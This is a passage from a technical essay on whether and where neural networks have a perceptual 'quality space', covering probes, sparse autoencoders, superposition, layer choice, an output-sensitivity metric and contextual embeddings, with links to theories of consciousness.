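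But the capacity belongs to the network and the probe together. Hewitt similarly writes in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe tests whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe". A person needs no added equipment to guess or show priming. If a brain scanner could distinguish a person's responses to two greys, but nothing the person did ever depended on the difference, we wouldn't say the person could tell the greys apart.

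The argument works better when the later reader is already part of the network. A vision-language model might use the exact shade of a car when asked about its colour but not when asked to name its make. As with tests of thresholds, experimenters should try several questions before concluding that the network does not use what a probe reads.

### When a probe passes the use test

A probe passes the use test when altering the probed direction changes what the network discriminates in the way predicted from the probe. In the toy network, a probe that reads h1 passes because adding 0.5 to h1 changes the answer for A to the answer for B, but a probe that reads h2 fails because adding 0.8 to h2 has no effect.

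Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, ran a test like this for colour. They replaced a photograph's colour direction in the activations of three models with the direction for another colour, then asked each model what colour the object was. With directions from probes, the models named the new colour 3.7, 61.1 and 3.7 per cent of the time. With directions from the average activation for each colour, they did so 84.7, 88.4 and 95.7 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that a probe's weights are suited to reading an activation, not to changing it, a mismatch that Park and colleagues examine.

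The average activations also predicted some of the models' behaviour. When the models searched for a coloured shape among others, they missed it more often if the others had similar activations. When they judged which of several colours was most like a target, similarity between the average activations correlated with their confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around the colour wheel. The two measures predicted which colour the models chose about equally well.

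This is good evidence that the models use these directions, but it doesn't establish a quality space. Savietto and colleagues replaced one of six named colours with another, and a direction can change a colour's name without giving the right distances between shades. A closer test would use two shades that a model can only just tell apart in an odd-one-out task. Moving the activation for one shade along the probe's directions until the probe puts it at zero distance from the other should reduce the model's accuracy to chance. Moving it the same distance in directions the probe ignores should make no difference. The changed activations would also have to resemble natural ones because, as Emneby and colleagues note, interventions can mislead by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

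To pass such tests everywhere, a distance probe would need BᵀB to match G, up to an overall scale, in every direction that natural activations take. In the toy network, B = (2, 0) makes BᵀB equal to G at A. But G varies across activations and BᵀB does not, so where the probability of "yes" is 0.99, the same probe gives a small step five times its length under G. A single matrix can therefore match the network's discriminations only over a limited region. Even there, the probe can be useful because it links a direction to a known property, such as hue, whereas G gives only lengths along that direction.

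## Are sparse features a better basis for the space than raw activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a long list called a dictionary. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a researcher to choose a property in advance. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as rugby or the Android operating system. If a network computes with features like these, comparing inputs by their active features may give a better quality space than comparing their raw activations.

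### Superposition

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The theory of superposition explains this by proposing that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*). The features' directions then have to overlap.

Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. When features 1 and 2 are both active, also at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

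Overlap also distorts raw similarities. In this plane, an input with feature 1 and an input with feature 2 have a cosine similarity of −0.5 because there isn't enough room, even if the two features are unrelated.

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) found that sparse sums of features fit the activations of several language models significantly better than they fit control data. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that networks that learn to classify recover the underlying features only up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then separate the features.

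Sparsity is promising for the redescription test. Suppose each activation in a plane contains just one of two features, so the activations all lie on two lines. Any invertible matrix maps these to two lines, so a researcher can work out which inputs share a feature before or after the change. But the matrix can stretch one line more than the other, so the strengths of the features and the distances between inputs on different lines remain undetermined.

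### How a sparse autoencoder works

For an activation h, an SAE computes a list of feature strengths f, and from it a reconstruction ĥ:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and σ is an operation such as ReLU that leaves most strengths at zero. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

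The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises using many features, often by adding up their strengths, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A variant called TopK instead keeps only the k largest strengths.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2 Small, whose activations are vectors of 768 numbers. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 features, of which only 35 to 44 were active at a time on average. Setting the activations to zero greatly increases the model's prediction loss. Replacing them with an SAE's reconstructions avoided 91.5 per cent of that increase with the smallest SAE and 98.0 per cent with the largest.

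Two activations can be very close and share no active feature. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps only the strongest feature, its constants are zero, and its two directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation X = (0.95, 0.30) has strengths of 0.95 and 0.94, so the SAE keeps the first feature. Y = (0.95, 0.33) has strengths of 0.95 and 0.96, so the SAE keeps the second. Another activation, Z = (1.90, 0.30), has the same active feature as X. The toy network would treat these activations as follows:

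| Pair | Raw distance | Distance between feature strengths | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.03 | 1.35 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| X and Z | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 and 0.97 |

By feature strengths, X is nearer to Z than to Y, although the network cannot discriminate X from Y and answers very differently for Z. This happens because the SAE can use only one feature for each input. With two, it could represent X as 0.55 of the first feature plus 0.50 of the second, and Y as 0.51 of the first plus 0.55 of the second, which would put X and Y only 0.06 apart.

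### Can a code be both sparse and smooth?

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists properties that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. One of them is "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'". A code is sparse if relatively few neurons represent each quality, and smooth if it varies continuously instead of sorting stimuli into absolute categories.

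This indicator comes from perceptual reality monitoring, a theory on which a sensory signal becomes conscious when a monitoring process classifies it as reflecting the outside world. It also holds that consciousness requires qualities, and that having a quality requires an implicit grasp of how similar it is to others. One hypothesis is that this grasp depends on sparse and smooth coding. According to an abstract on World Wide, a website for research talks, both properties also help with metacognition (monitoring one's own mental processes) and generalisation.

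Butlin, Long and many of the same colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 with *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, which Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* called "a rare bright spot".

Extreme sparsity destroys smoothness. If each of a hundred tones on a scale activates only its own neuron, with a strength of 1, every pair of tones is 1.41 apart and no tone lies between two others. If each tone also activates the neurons on either side of its own, then away from the ends of the scale, tones one step apart are still 1.41 apart, but tones two steps apart are 2.00 apart, and tones three or more steps apart are 2.45 apart. This code is still sparse, and it puts nearby tones in the right order. Distances stop growing after three steps, so we would have to sum small steps to recover larger differences, as Fechner did.

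A code can be both sparse and smooth if similar stimuli share active units. But the sparse autoencoder's penalty discourages such sharing, because it is usually larger when three features are active than when one is.

Butlin and colleagues expect AI systems to meet this condition fairly easily, since all deep networks have smooth representation spaces and familiar techniques can make them sparse. A network in superposition may be sparse in features but not in neurons, because few of its features are active at once but each involves many neurons. An SAE has few active units, but its code is not part of the network.

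Even if a network meets the condition, it could have many different quality spaces, because rescaling a neuron can change which inputs are nearest to each other without making the activations less smooth or sparse.

### Does the network respond to features?

There is good evidence that features affect what a network does. For example, deleting some of the features in a truthfulness probe changed many of a model's answers. Later layers also respond somewhat differently to mixtures of features than to mixtures of random directions.

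Giglemiani and colleagues tested combinations of features at an early layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved 1,000 natural activations towards various targets in 100 small steps, and recorded the step at which the final activation changed fastest. The earlier this step, the more sensitive the model is to movement in that direction.

| Target | Average step of the jump |
|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 41 |
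| Features matched for frequency and for similarity of direction | 43 |
| Features matched for frequency only | 50 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52 |

The model was only slightly more sensitive to combinations of features than to random points, unless the features had the right relations to one another. Even the best combinations lacked the stable regions that surround natural activations. A quality space built from features would therefore need rules about which features can occur together and how strongly. Human colour has similar limits, since no visible colour combines the greatest brightness with the strongest saturation.

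Giglemiani and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Lindsey that removing a feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling the feature's strength. Both changes move the activation by the same Euclidean distance, so equal differences in a feature's strength need not affect the network equally.

### Different dictionaries give different neighbours

Leask and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a large enough SAE would find one true set of features, as researchers once hoped. One is that a larger dictionary often splits a feature into more specific ones. For instance, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

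A larger dictionary can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features and represent a blue square with "blue" and "square", each with a strength of 1. Training penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 2 here. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the same input with a single "blue square" feature. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles, this feature has a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is identical and the penalty is lower, so training favours the merged feature.

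This merging changes which inputs are similar:

| Pair | Distance with six features | Distance with nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square and blue circle | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Blue square and red triangle | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With six features, a blue square is more like a blue circle than like a red triangle, but with nine features it is equally different from both.

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features, meaning no feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with theirs. One unmatched feature responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. When that feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some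 information as well as dividing it differently.

They then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a larger dictionary. It had 2,304 features, about four of them active for each direction, and explained 55 per cent of the variance. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. GPT-4o-mini, asked which of five original features matched such a breakdown, chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. This is strong evidence that many features are not basic units, though the study covered only two language models and did not include the largest dictionaries.

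Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B but with different random starting weights, shared only about 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000 features.

Another problem is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "short". Because "short" begins with S, the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by including the S direction in the "short" feature and leaving the S feature off for that word. "Short" and "ship" then share no active feature, even though the S feature fits both.

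Two dictionaries with different features could still agree on which inputs are similar, just as two maps with different grids can agree on distances. One way to make them agree is to account for the overlap between feature directions, which gives the distance between reconstructions:

‖ĥ − ĥ′‖² = (f − f′)ᵀ W_decᵀ W_dec (f − f′)

In the example of coloured shapes, the distances between reconstructions are 1.41 and 2.00 for both dictionaries. But an accurate reconstruction is nearly the same as the original activation, so these are nearly the raw Euclidean distances and depend on the coordinates in the same way. Comparing feature strengths directly makes the distances depend on the dictionary. Changing the dictionary doesn't change the network, so distances based on feature strengths fail the redescription test even when the network's own coordinates stay fixed.

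### Curved features

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent many of the quantities they compute as directions. In 2024, Lewis Smith questioned its strongest form in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and Joshua Engels and colleagues found features that are better described as shapes than as directions. A group of SAE features in GPT-2 reconstructed the activations for weekday names as a circle, similar to the loop that Wurgaft and colleagues later found in Llama.

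Suppose a network's activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Monday is then 0.87 from Tuesday, 1.56 from Wednesday and 1.95 from Thursday. An SAE that gives each day a separate feature of strength 1 puts every pair of days 1.41 apart, so these distances no longer reflect the order of the week. We could recover the order from the feature directions, but only by looking at several features together.

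A dictionary of straight directions also has trouble reconstructing a curve. Near any point, a curve departs from its tangent line by about half its curvature times the square of the distance travelled. On a circle of radius 1, the gap is about 0.08 after a distance of 0.4 and about 0.02 after 0.2. Using many features, each for a short stretch of the curve, therefore reduces the error, but it also splits one graded quality among many separate units.

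Zaher and colleagues studied this effect in 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. An earlier study of a GPT-4 model had found that, with 50 active features, the reducible part of an SAE's error is proportional to n^−0.181, where n is the total number of features. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts that part by about 12 per cent. Zaher and colleagues found that the exponent varies between layers and is closely related to the shape of the surface that activations occupy. In the larger model, one measure of curvature explained 93 per cent of the variation between layers. It also predicted the exponent of layers left out of the fit better than depth alone did.

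Curvature and dimension vary together in real models, so the researchers also built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary the two separately. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature explained 9 per cent. At the largest dictionary size, however, curvature explained 51 per cent of the variation in the remaining error, while the number of dimensions explained 23 per cent. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

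These results suggest that adding features will only slowly reduce the error from representing a curved surface with straight directions. The experiments could not establish whether any error would remain with an unlimited dictionary. The Gemma SAEs of different sizes also received different amounts of training, which may have affected how quickly their error fell as size increased.

### Training inherits the Euclidean metric

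The usual SAE loss measures reconstruction error by Euclidean distance, so it favours features that explain large differences in the raw numbers, whether or not those differences affect the output. The toy network shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an SAE has one feature and its constant is fixed at A, so it reconstructs A perfectly with the feature off. If the feature points along h1, the SAE reconstructs B perfectly but leaves a squared error of 0.64 for C. If it points along h2, the SAE reconstructs C perfectly and leaves a squared error of only 0.25 for B, so training will point the feature along h2.

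The resulting SAE gives A and B the same code and separates A from C, which is the reverse of what the network discriminates. Replacing the squared error with

(h − ĥ)ᵀ G (h − ĥ)

solves the problem here. With G taken at A, missing B costs 1 and missing C costs nothing, so training would choose h1. Zaher and colleagues suggest using the model's output in the training objective, but leave this for future work.

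Giglemiani and colleagues describe related evidence from language models. In 2024, Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token predictions more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the original. Lee and Heimersheim then found that the reconstruction errors were not unusually harmful compared with more realistic alternatives. They also found that features from SAEs trained on the model's output had no stronger effect on that output than ordinary features. Changing the training objective may therefore help less in practice than the toy example suggests.

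### Qualities or axes?

On Rosenthal's account, a single feature can cover more than one quality. Two shades of blue might activate the same feature with strengths of 3.0 and 3.4, and if the network can tell them apart, they have different qualities. Splitting the feature in a larger dictionary would not solve the mismatch, because the number of qualities would then depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and the splits might not match the network's just noticeable differences.

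Features are more plausible as axes along which a network's qualities vary. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, say that experiences must share at least one dimension, such as brightness, to be experienced as similar. They also discuss a study in which macaque brains represented each face by combining activity along 50 dimensions. An SAE similarly represents an activation as a combination of features with different strengths.

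Sparse features differ from a dimension like brightness, which every colour has, because only a few inputs activate any given feature. With about 44 of 98,304 features active for each input, many pairs of inputs will share few or none. X and Y show that even nearly identical activations can have no active features in common.

An axis should also mean the same thing along its whole length. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature, from a close relative of an SAE, that responded most strongly to computer code and more weakly to a wide variety of text. An increase in that feature's strength is not like an increase in brightness. This one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

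If we use features as axes, we need a scale for each one. The output-sensitivity metric can provide it by giving the length of a unit step in the feature's direction. At A in the toy network, this length is 2 for a feature along h1 and 0 for a feature along h2. Distances would then come entirely from G, so changing the dictionary would change the axes used to describe a step between activations but not the step's length.

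Features would have a larger role under the theory that Hakwan Lau defends. As Fleming and Shea explain it, a monitoring mechanism keeps indices that pick out sensory states, and what an experience is like depends on how similar the indices are, not how similar the states are. A network with such a mechanism could use its own sparse code, and distances within that code would affect its behavior. An SAE's features cannot have this role, because a researcher adds the SAE after training and the network never uses the SAE's output.

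## At which layer should the space be sought?

A researcher must choose a layer before using raw distances, probes or sparse features. The choice matters because two inputs can be close together at one layer and far apart at another.

### How neighbours change from layer to layer

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured these changes with neighbourhood overlap, the fraction of an input's nearest neighbours, by Euclidean distance, that are the same at two layers. If six of a picture's ten nearest neighbours at layer 5 are still among its ten nearest at layer 6, the overlap is 0.6.

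The study covered transformers for protein sequences and for images, with each input represented by its activations averaged over all positions. In the protein models, the overlap between consecutive layers (the share of a point's neighbours that stay the same) was about 0.5 over the first 40 per cent of the network. In the larger protein models it then rose above 0.9, before falling again near the output. In the image models the overlap rose from about 0.7 to about 0.9, and neighbours also changed a lot in the last layers. Earlier research on convolutional networks had found large changes only in the very last layers.

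Even an overlap of 0.9 allows a lot of drift. If every layer replaced a random tenth of the neighbours, and none returned, about 35 per cent of the original neighbours would remain after ten layers.

A network's activations can also group inputs by meaning at one layer and not at another. In the middle layers of the protein models, about 80 per cent of a protein's nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives, but at the last hidden layer only about 40 per cent were.

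In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) tracked individual words instead of whole inputs. They compared two encoders, which read text in both directions, with two decoders (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B), in which each position draws only on earlier ones. Proper nouns kept fairly stable neighbours throughout. Function words such as "the" and "of" kept their original neighbours best in the encoders and worst in the middle layers of the decoders.

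Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a decoder can relate "the" to its noun only after processing the noun. This can't be the full explanation, because the activation at "the" never receives information from later words. More likely, the activation gradually stops representing the current word and starts predicting the next one, which is how they describe a decoder's last layer. In that layer, the activations at "the" in "she walked the" and "my" in "he stroked my" could be close neighbours because "dog" is a likely next word for both phrases.

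### Choosing the layer that best matches people

Researchers often choose the layer that works best on some task. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested activations from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, by an average of 2 to 16 per cent.

Four image transformers (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE) instead improved all the way to the last layer. A fifth, AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, did best in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict what comes next matters more than whether it processes text or images. Such training can't be the only cause, because BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, also did better at a middle layer than at its last.

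The labels for such tasks come from people, so the layer that scores best is the one whose neighbours best fit human categories. Comparisons with human brains and judgements apply the same standard more directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies in which the middle or mid-to-late layers of language models usually matched brain recordings best. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) describes a comparison with people's judgements of image similarity that picked the best-matching layer separately for each participant.

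Choosing the layer that best matches a person is a sensible way to ask how closely a model can resemble them, but it can't identify the network's own quality space. If layer 12 best matches one participant and layer 20 best matches another, the network's space would depend on whom we compared it with. Chance will also usually make the best of 40 correlations look better than a typical one, unless the researchers choose the layer on one set of data and measure the match on another.

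Neuroscientists have a better reason to choose a brain area in this way. Fleming and Shea cite studies that decoded colours from both V1 and V4, two areas of the visual cortex, but found the structure of human colour space only in V4. They take this as a sign that V4 but not V1 contributes to colour experience. Human similarity judgements are the standard for human brains, so the equivalent standard for a network is its own behaviour.

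Schiekiera and colleagues applied such a standard by comparing eight language models' word choices with the same models' activations. With prompts that focused on the word, such as a question about its meaning, the match was best about 30 per cent of the way through the network. When they averaged each word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match was at about 72 per cent. The best-matching layer changed with the text around the word, so even a model's own behaviour didn't identify a single layer. These results are correlations, so they don't show that the models' choices depended on the best-matching layer.

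### Why the output-sensitivity metric gives the same answer at every layer

The output-sensitivity metric, G, largely avoids the choice of layer. Let A be the Jacobian of the step from one layer to the next, so that a small change δh at layer 1 becomes A δh at layer 2. Both describe the same change in the output, so they must have the same length:

δhᵀ G₁ δh = (A δh)ᵀ G₂ (A δh), and therefore G₁ = Aᵀ G₂ A

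Wang and colleagues prove this relation for every pair of adjacent layers. Now let J₁ and J₂ be the Jacobians from the input to the two layers. By the chain rule J₂ = A J₁, so carrying G₂ back to the input gives

J₂ᵀ G₂ J₂ = J₁ᵀ Aᵀ G₂ A J₁ = J₁ᵀ G₁ J₁

Carrying G₁ back gives this result. The same argument applies at each layer, so small changes to the input have the same lengths whichever layer we calculate them through.

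We can check this by adding a second layer to the toy network. As before, the first layer computes h1 = x1 and h2 = 2 × x2. The second computes k1 = 2 × h1 and k2 = h2 / 4, and the score is 2 × k1 − 4, so the network gives the same answers as the original. At input A, the nonzero entry of G is 4 at the first layer and 1 at the second. But a change of 0.1 in x1 moves h1 by 0.1 and k1 by 0.2, and each step has length 0.2 under that layer's G.

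| Measure | Change of 0.1 in | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-sensitivity metric | x1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output-sensitivity metric | x2 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | x1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean distance | x2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| d-prime, noise of 0.5 at the layer | x1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| d-prime, noise of 0.5 at the layer | x2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

By both Euclidean distance and d-prime, x2 matters twice as much as x1 at the first layer but a quarter as much at the second. The two d-prime calculations disagree because each assumes fresh noise at its own layer. If the noise entered at the first layer and passed through to the second, its standard deviation there would be 1.0 for k1 and 0.125 for k2, and d-prime would be 0.2 for x1 and 0.4 for x2 at both layers. Noise that is really part of a network therefore doesn't produce this disagreement, although a later layer that discards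 information can still lower d-prime.

One of the two conditions for the argument for G is that every route from input to output passes through the layer, so in a transformer we must take the activations at all positions together. If we computed G before the first attention step for only the last word of "refund order please", changing "refund" would seem to have no effect on the next word. Wang and colleagues computed G for one activation vector at a time, which suits steering but doesn't give the metric for a whole prompt.

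To get the same distance at every layer between inputs that are far apart, we also have to allow only paths that inputs can produce. Every path through the activations at one layer maps to a path of equal length at the next, but the next layer may also contain shorter paths that don't come from the earlier one. The shortest distance between two inputs can therefore shrink with depth. Suppose, as before, that a model gives the right day of the week a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. At the output, the Fisher–Rao distance from Monday to Thursday is 3.14, along a path that mixes the two answers directly, but a path through the outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday has a length of at least 5.82. Prompts have no continuous path between them, so for a language model a researcher also has to choose a path, such as a curve fitted through the activations for real prompts.

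### Sensory, workspace and higher-order accounts

A particular stage could still matter if only some of a system's similarities shape its experience. Fleming and Shea compare three kinds of theory about which similarities do so in humans, and each suggests looking for something different in a network.

They also distinguish two views of what a quality space contributes to experience. On the "instantiated relations" view, a person experiences only the relations between qualities that are actually present, such as the red and orange in a sunset. On the "whole-structure" view, the whole space affects what red is like, even when no other colour is present.

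Localist theories hold that activity in sensory areas is enough for conscious experience. On these theories, we would look for an image model's quality space in the stages that process colour and shape before the model begins any particular task. Fleming and Shea mention that the early layers of image networks have a geometry similar to that of human visual areas, but this comparison again uses people as the standard.

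One proposed test of the whole-structure view is to change the structure of the activation space, recreate the same local pattern of activity, and find out whether the experience changes. This experiment would be uninformative in a feedforward network. If a researcher altered the weights before a layer and restored that layer's full activation, all later activations would be the same as before, so the network could not report a difference. Altering the later weights could change its reports, but it could also change what the network discriminates.

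According to workspace theories, information becomes conscious when a stage of limited capacity shares it with many other processes. Stanislas Dehaene's version requires the workspace to copy the sensory content in full. Fleming and Shea point out that similarities lost in the copying would then not shape experience, though they could still affect behaviour. A space measured in the workspace could therefore fail the zero-distance test by leaving out discriminations that the system makes. Less demanding versions require only that the information be shared, so the original sensory similarities would count.

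The main evidence for such a stage in language models comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they measured each activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words, which they call the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers and find several close similarities to the human workspace. But Rosenthal also counts forced guesses and priming as discriminations, so a space limited to what the model can verbalise would probably be too coarse for his account.

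Finding a workspace also doesn't show that later stages use its content. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built small language models in which one module tracks who holds each object and another tracks where each person is. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They inserted the first module's message from the second input into the model's run on the first, then asked where the football was. The answer would be "room" if the message had no effect, "kitchen" if the model passed on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it combined the message with the locations in the first input.

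Their four main models gave the combined answer in 97 per cent of cases. Two other models differed only in their training data, but one passed on the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the information in all 512. In another workspace design, replacing the broadcast changed none of 2,048 answers. A similar test for a quality space would replace the message about one shade with the message about a slightly different shade and check whether the network's later choices shifted by the right amount.

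Workspace theories also predict ignition, a sudden spread of information once a stimulus is strong enough. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for a parallel in language models by training probes at every layer and measuring how steeply their accuracy rose with depth. The average steepness was 130 for ordinary transformers and 69 for models without attention. By Rahbar's own formula, most of the rise then takes 0.03 and 0.06 of a layer, respectively. But a probe can read only whole layers, so both values mean little more than a jump between neighbouring layers. Rahbar also predicted that steepness would increase steadily with the strength of the input signal, and it did not. This is a serious problem because researchers vary stimulus strength when they study ignition in people.

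Higher-order theories hold that a state becomes conscious when the system represents or monitors it. On Rosenthal's version, a person's thoughts about a mental quality represent it by its location in quality space. But he also holds that discriminations fix that space, even for unconscious qualities, so finding a higher-order stage would be no reason to place the space there. Lau's version bases experience on a monitor's indices, so we would need to find the monitor to locate the space.

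In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and checked whether the model noticed the injected thought and named it correctly. The model succeeded most often when they inserted the pattern about two-thirds of the way through the network. Any monitoring of the pattern must have happened in later layers, since the earlier ones had already run. But naming a concept doesn't show that the monitor preserves similarities between concepts. Researchers could test that by inserting different concepts and checking whether the model confuses closely related ones more often than unrelated ones.

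### An early layer, the last layer, or no layer?

If we don't rely on a theory of consciousness, there are three natural places to look. The table applies the four tests to each, using Euclidean distance for the two layers and G, carried back to the input, for the whole network.

| Answer | Zero distance | JNDs | Redescription | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early layer | Fails, too fine | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |
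| The last layer | Fails in both directions | Fails | Fails | Passes for the next output |
| The whole network | Passes | Passes for small JNDs | Passes | Disputed |

The argument for an early layer is that discrimination classes can merge with depth but never split, so early layers have the finest grain. But an early layer also keeps differences that never affect the output, such as differences in x2 in the toy network. If the finest grain mattered most, the best layer would be the input itself, and the quality space would be the kind of map of physical stimuli that Clark rejects.

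The last layer seems a better choice because a difference must reach it to affect the next output. It can still contain differences that don't affect the output, such as differences in the length of the final activation vector in models that use RMSNorm. Distances in this layer also depend on how each coordinate is scaled, so the distance between two activations need not track the number of just-noticeable differences between them.

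The last layer is also too coarse for longer text. When a transformer predicts a later word, attention uses the activations that entered each layer at earlier positions, but not the final activations at those positions. The two "Paris" prompts described earlier could therefore have almost the same final activation and still lead to different text.

If the quality space belongs to the network's whole capacity to turn inputs into outputs, no layer needs to be special. Distances under G, added up along paths that inputs can produce, then pass the zero-distance and redescription tests. They also grow with the number of small JNDs. For a language model, all of this requires the output to include the whole continuation.

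The use test is harder to settle, because the distances between a layer's activations don't have to match the distances G gives. Someone who wants an arrangement inside the system will see this as a failure, and a localist could add that two networks with identical outputs might have different experiences. For a follower of Rosenthal, choosing a layer is like choosing coordinates, because G gives the same small lengths at any layer that all the information passes through.

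Researchers still need to pick a layer for some purposes, such as editing a colour to see how the model responds. They could measure the model's own discrimination thresholds with an odd-one-out task and find the layer where distances between activations best predict those thresholds, testing the match on colours they hadn't used to choose the layer. They should then swap the activations for two shades at that layer, at every position that carries the colour, and check that the model's choices swap too.

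## Does each input have a fixed place, or does context move it?

Within any one layer, a word's activation changes with the surrounding text. A language model first looks up each token in a table that holds one learned list of numbers per token, called its static embedding. GPT-2 Small's table has 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers each. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the example of "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". The model looks up the same embedding for "bank" both times, but attention then adds information from the earlier words, and the two activations become very different. Researchers call these later activations contextual.

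### How much of an activation does the word determine?

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared activations of the same word in different sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. One measure of how well a single fixed vector could replace all of a word's activations was the share of their variance that lies along the best single direction. Because activations are anisotropic, one direction explains much of the variance even for a random assortment of words, so Ethayarajh subtracted that baseline. The remainder averaged less than 5 per cent in every layer of all three models.

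This figure partly reflects the subtraction. If one direction explains 96 per cent of the variance for random words, the adjusted score can't exceed 4 per cent, however little context matters.

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", in six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The word itself accounted for 19 to 38 per cent of the variation in activations and its context for 56 to 72 per cent. Whether the word was a noun or a verb accounted for 1 to 3 per cent, and the remaining 2 to 8 per cent was specific to the combination of word and part of speech, such as "walk" used as a verb.

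When a word is used as a verb, we can't find its place just by adding one standard verb shift to its static place. After Houghton and colleagues removed the shift that all the words shared, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with at least 90 per cent accuracy in the two largest models.

### The case for the static table

A static embedding table gives one distance for every pair of tokens, about 1.26 billion pairs for GPT-2, and no prompt can change these distances. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clustered the static embeddings of RoBERTa-base and found a range of semantic information in the clusters.

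The network could not tell apart two tokens with identical embeddings, so the embedding table limits what it can discriminate. Otherwise, the table's distances don't measure what the network can tell apart, and they fail the redescription test just as distances between activations do.

Distances measured along the surface that the embeddings occupy may be no better. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether that surface is smooth. On a smooth two-dimensional sheet, doubling the distance from a point quadruples the number of tokens within that distance. In three dimensions, the number rises eightfold. A plot of count against distance with logarithmic axes is therefore a straight line whose slope is the number of dimensions. An abrupt change of slope near a token suggests a sharp point, a pinch or very strong curvature.

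The test found such irregularities at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B, and 33 and 40 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B. That is about one token in a thousand, but a token that passes the test may still be irregular. Llemma and Mistral have identical token lists but differ in which tokens are irregular. Several of the irregular tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", can be either nouns or verbs. Robinson and colleagues conclude that distance along the surface may not correspond to any difference in meaning, and that some tokens may be cut off from the rest.

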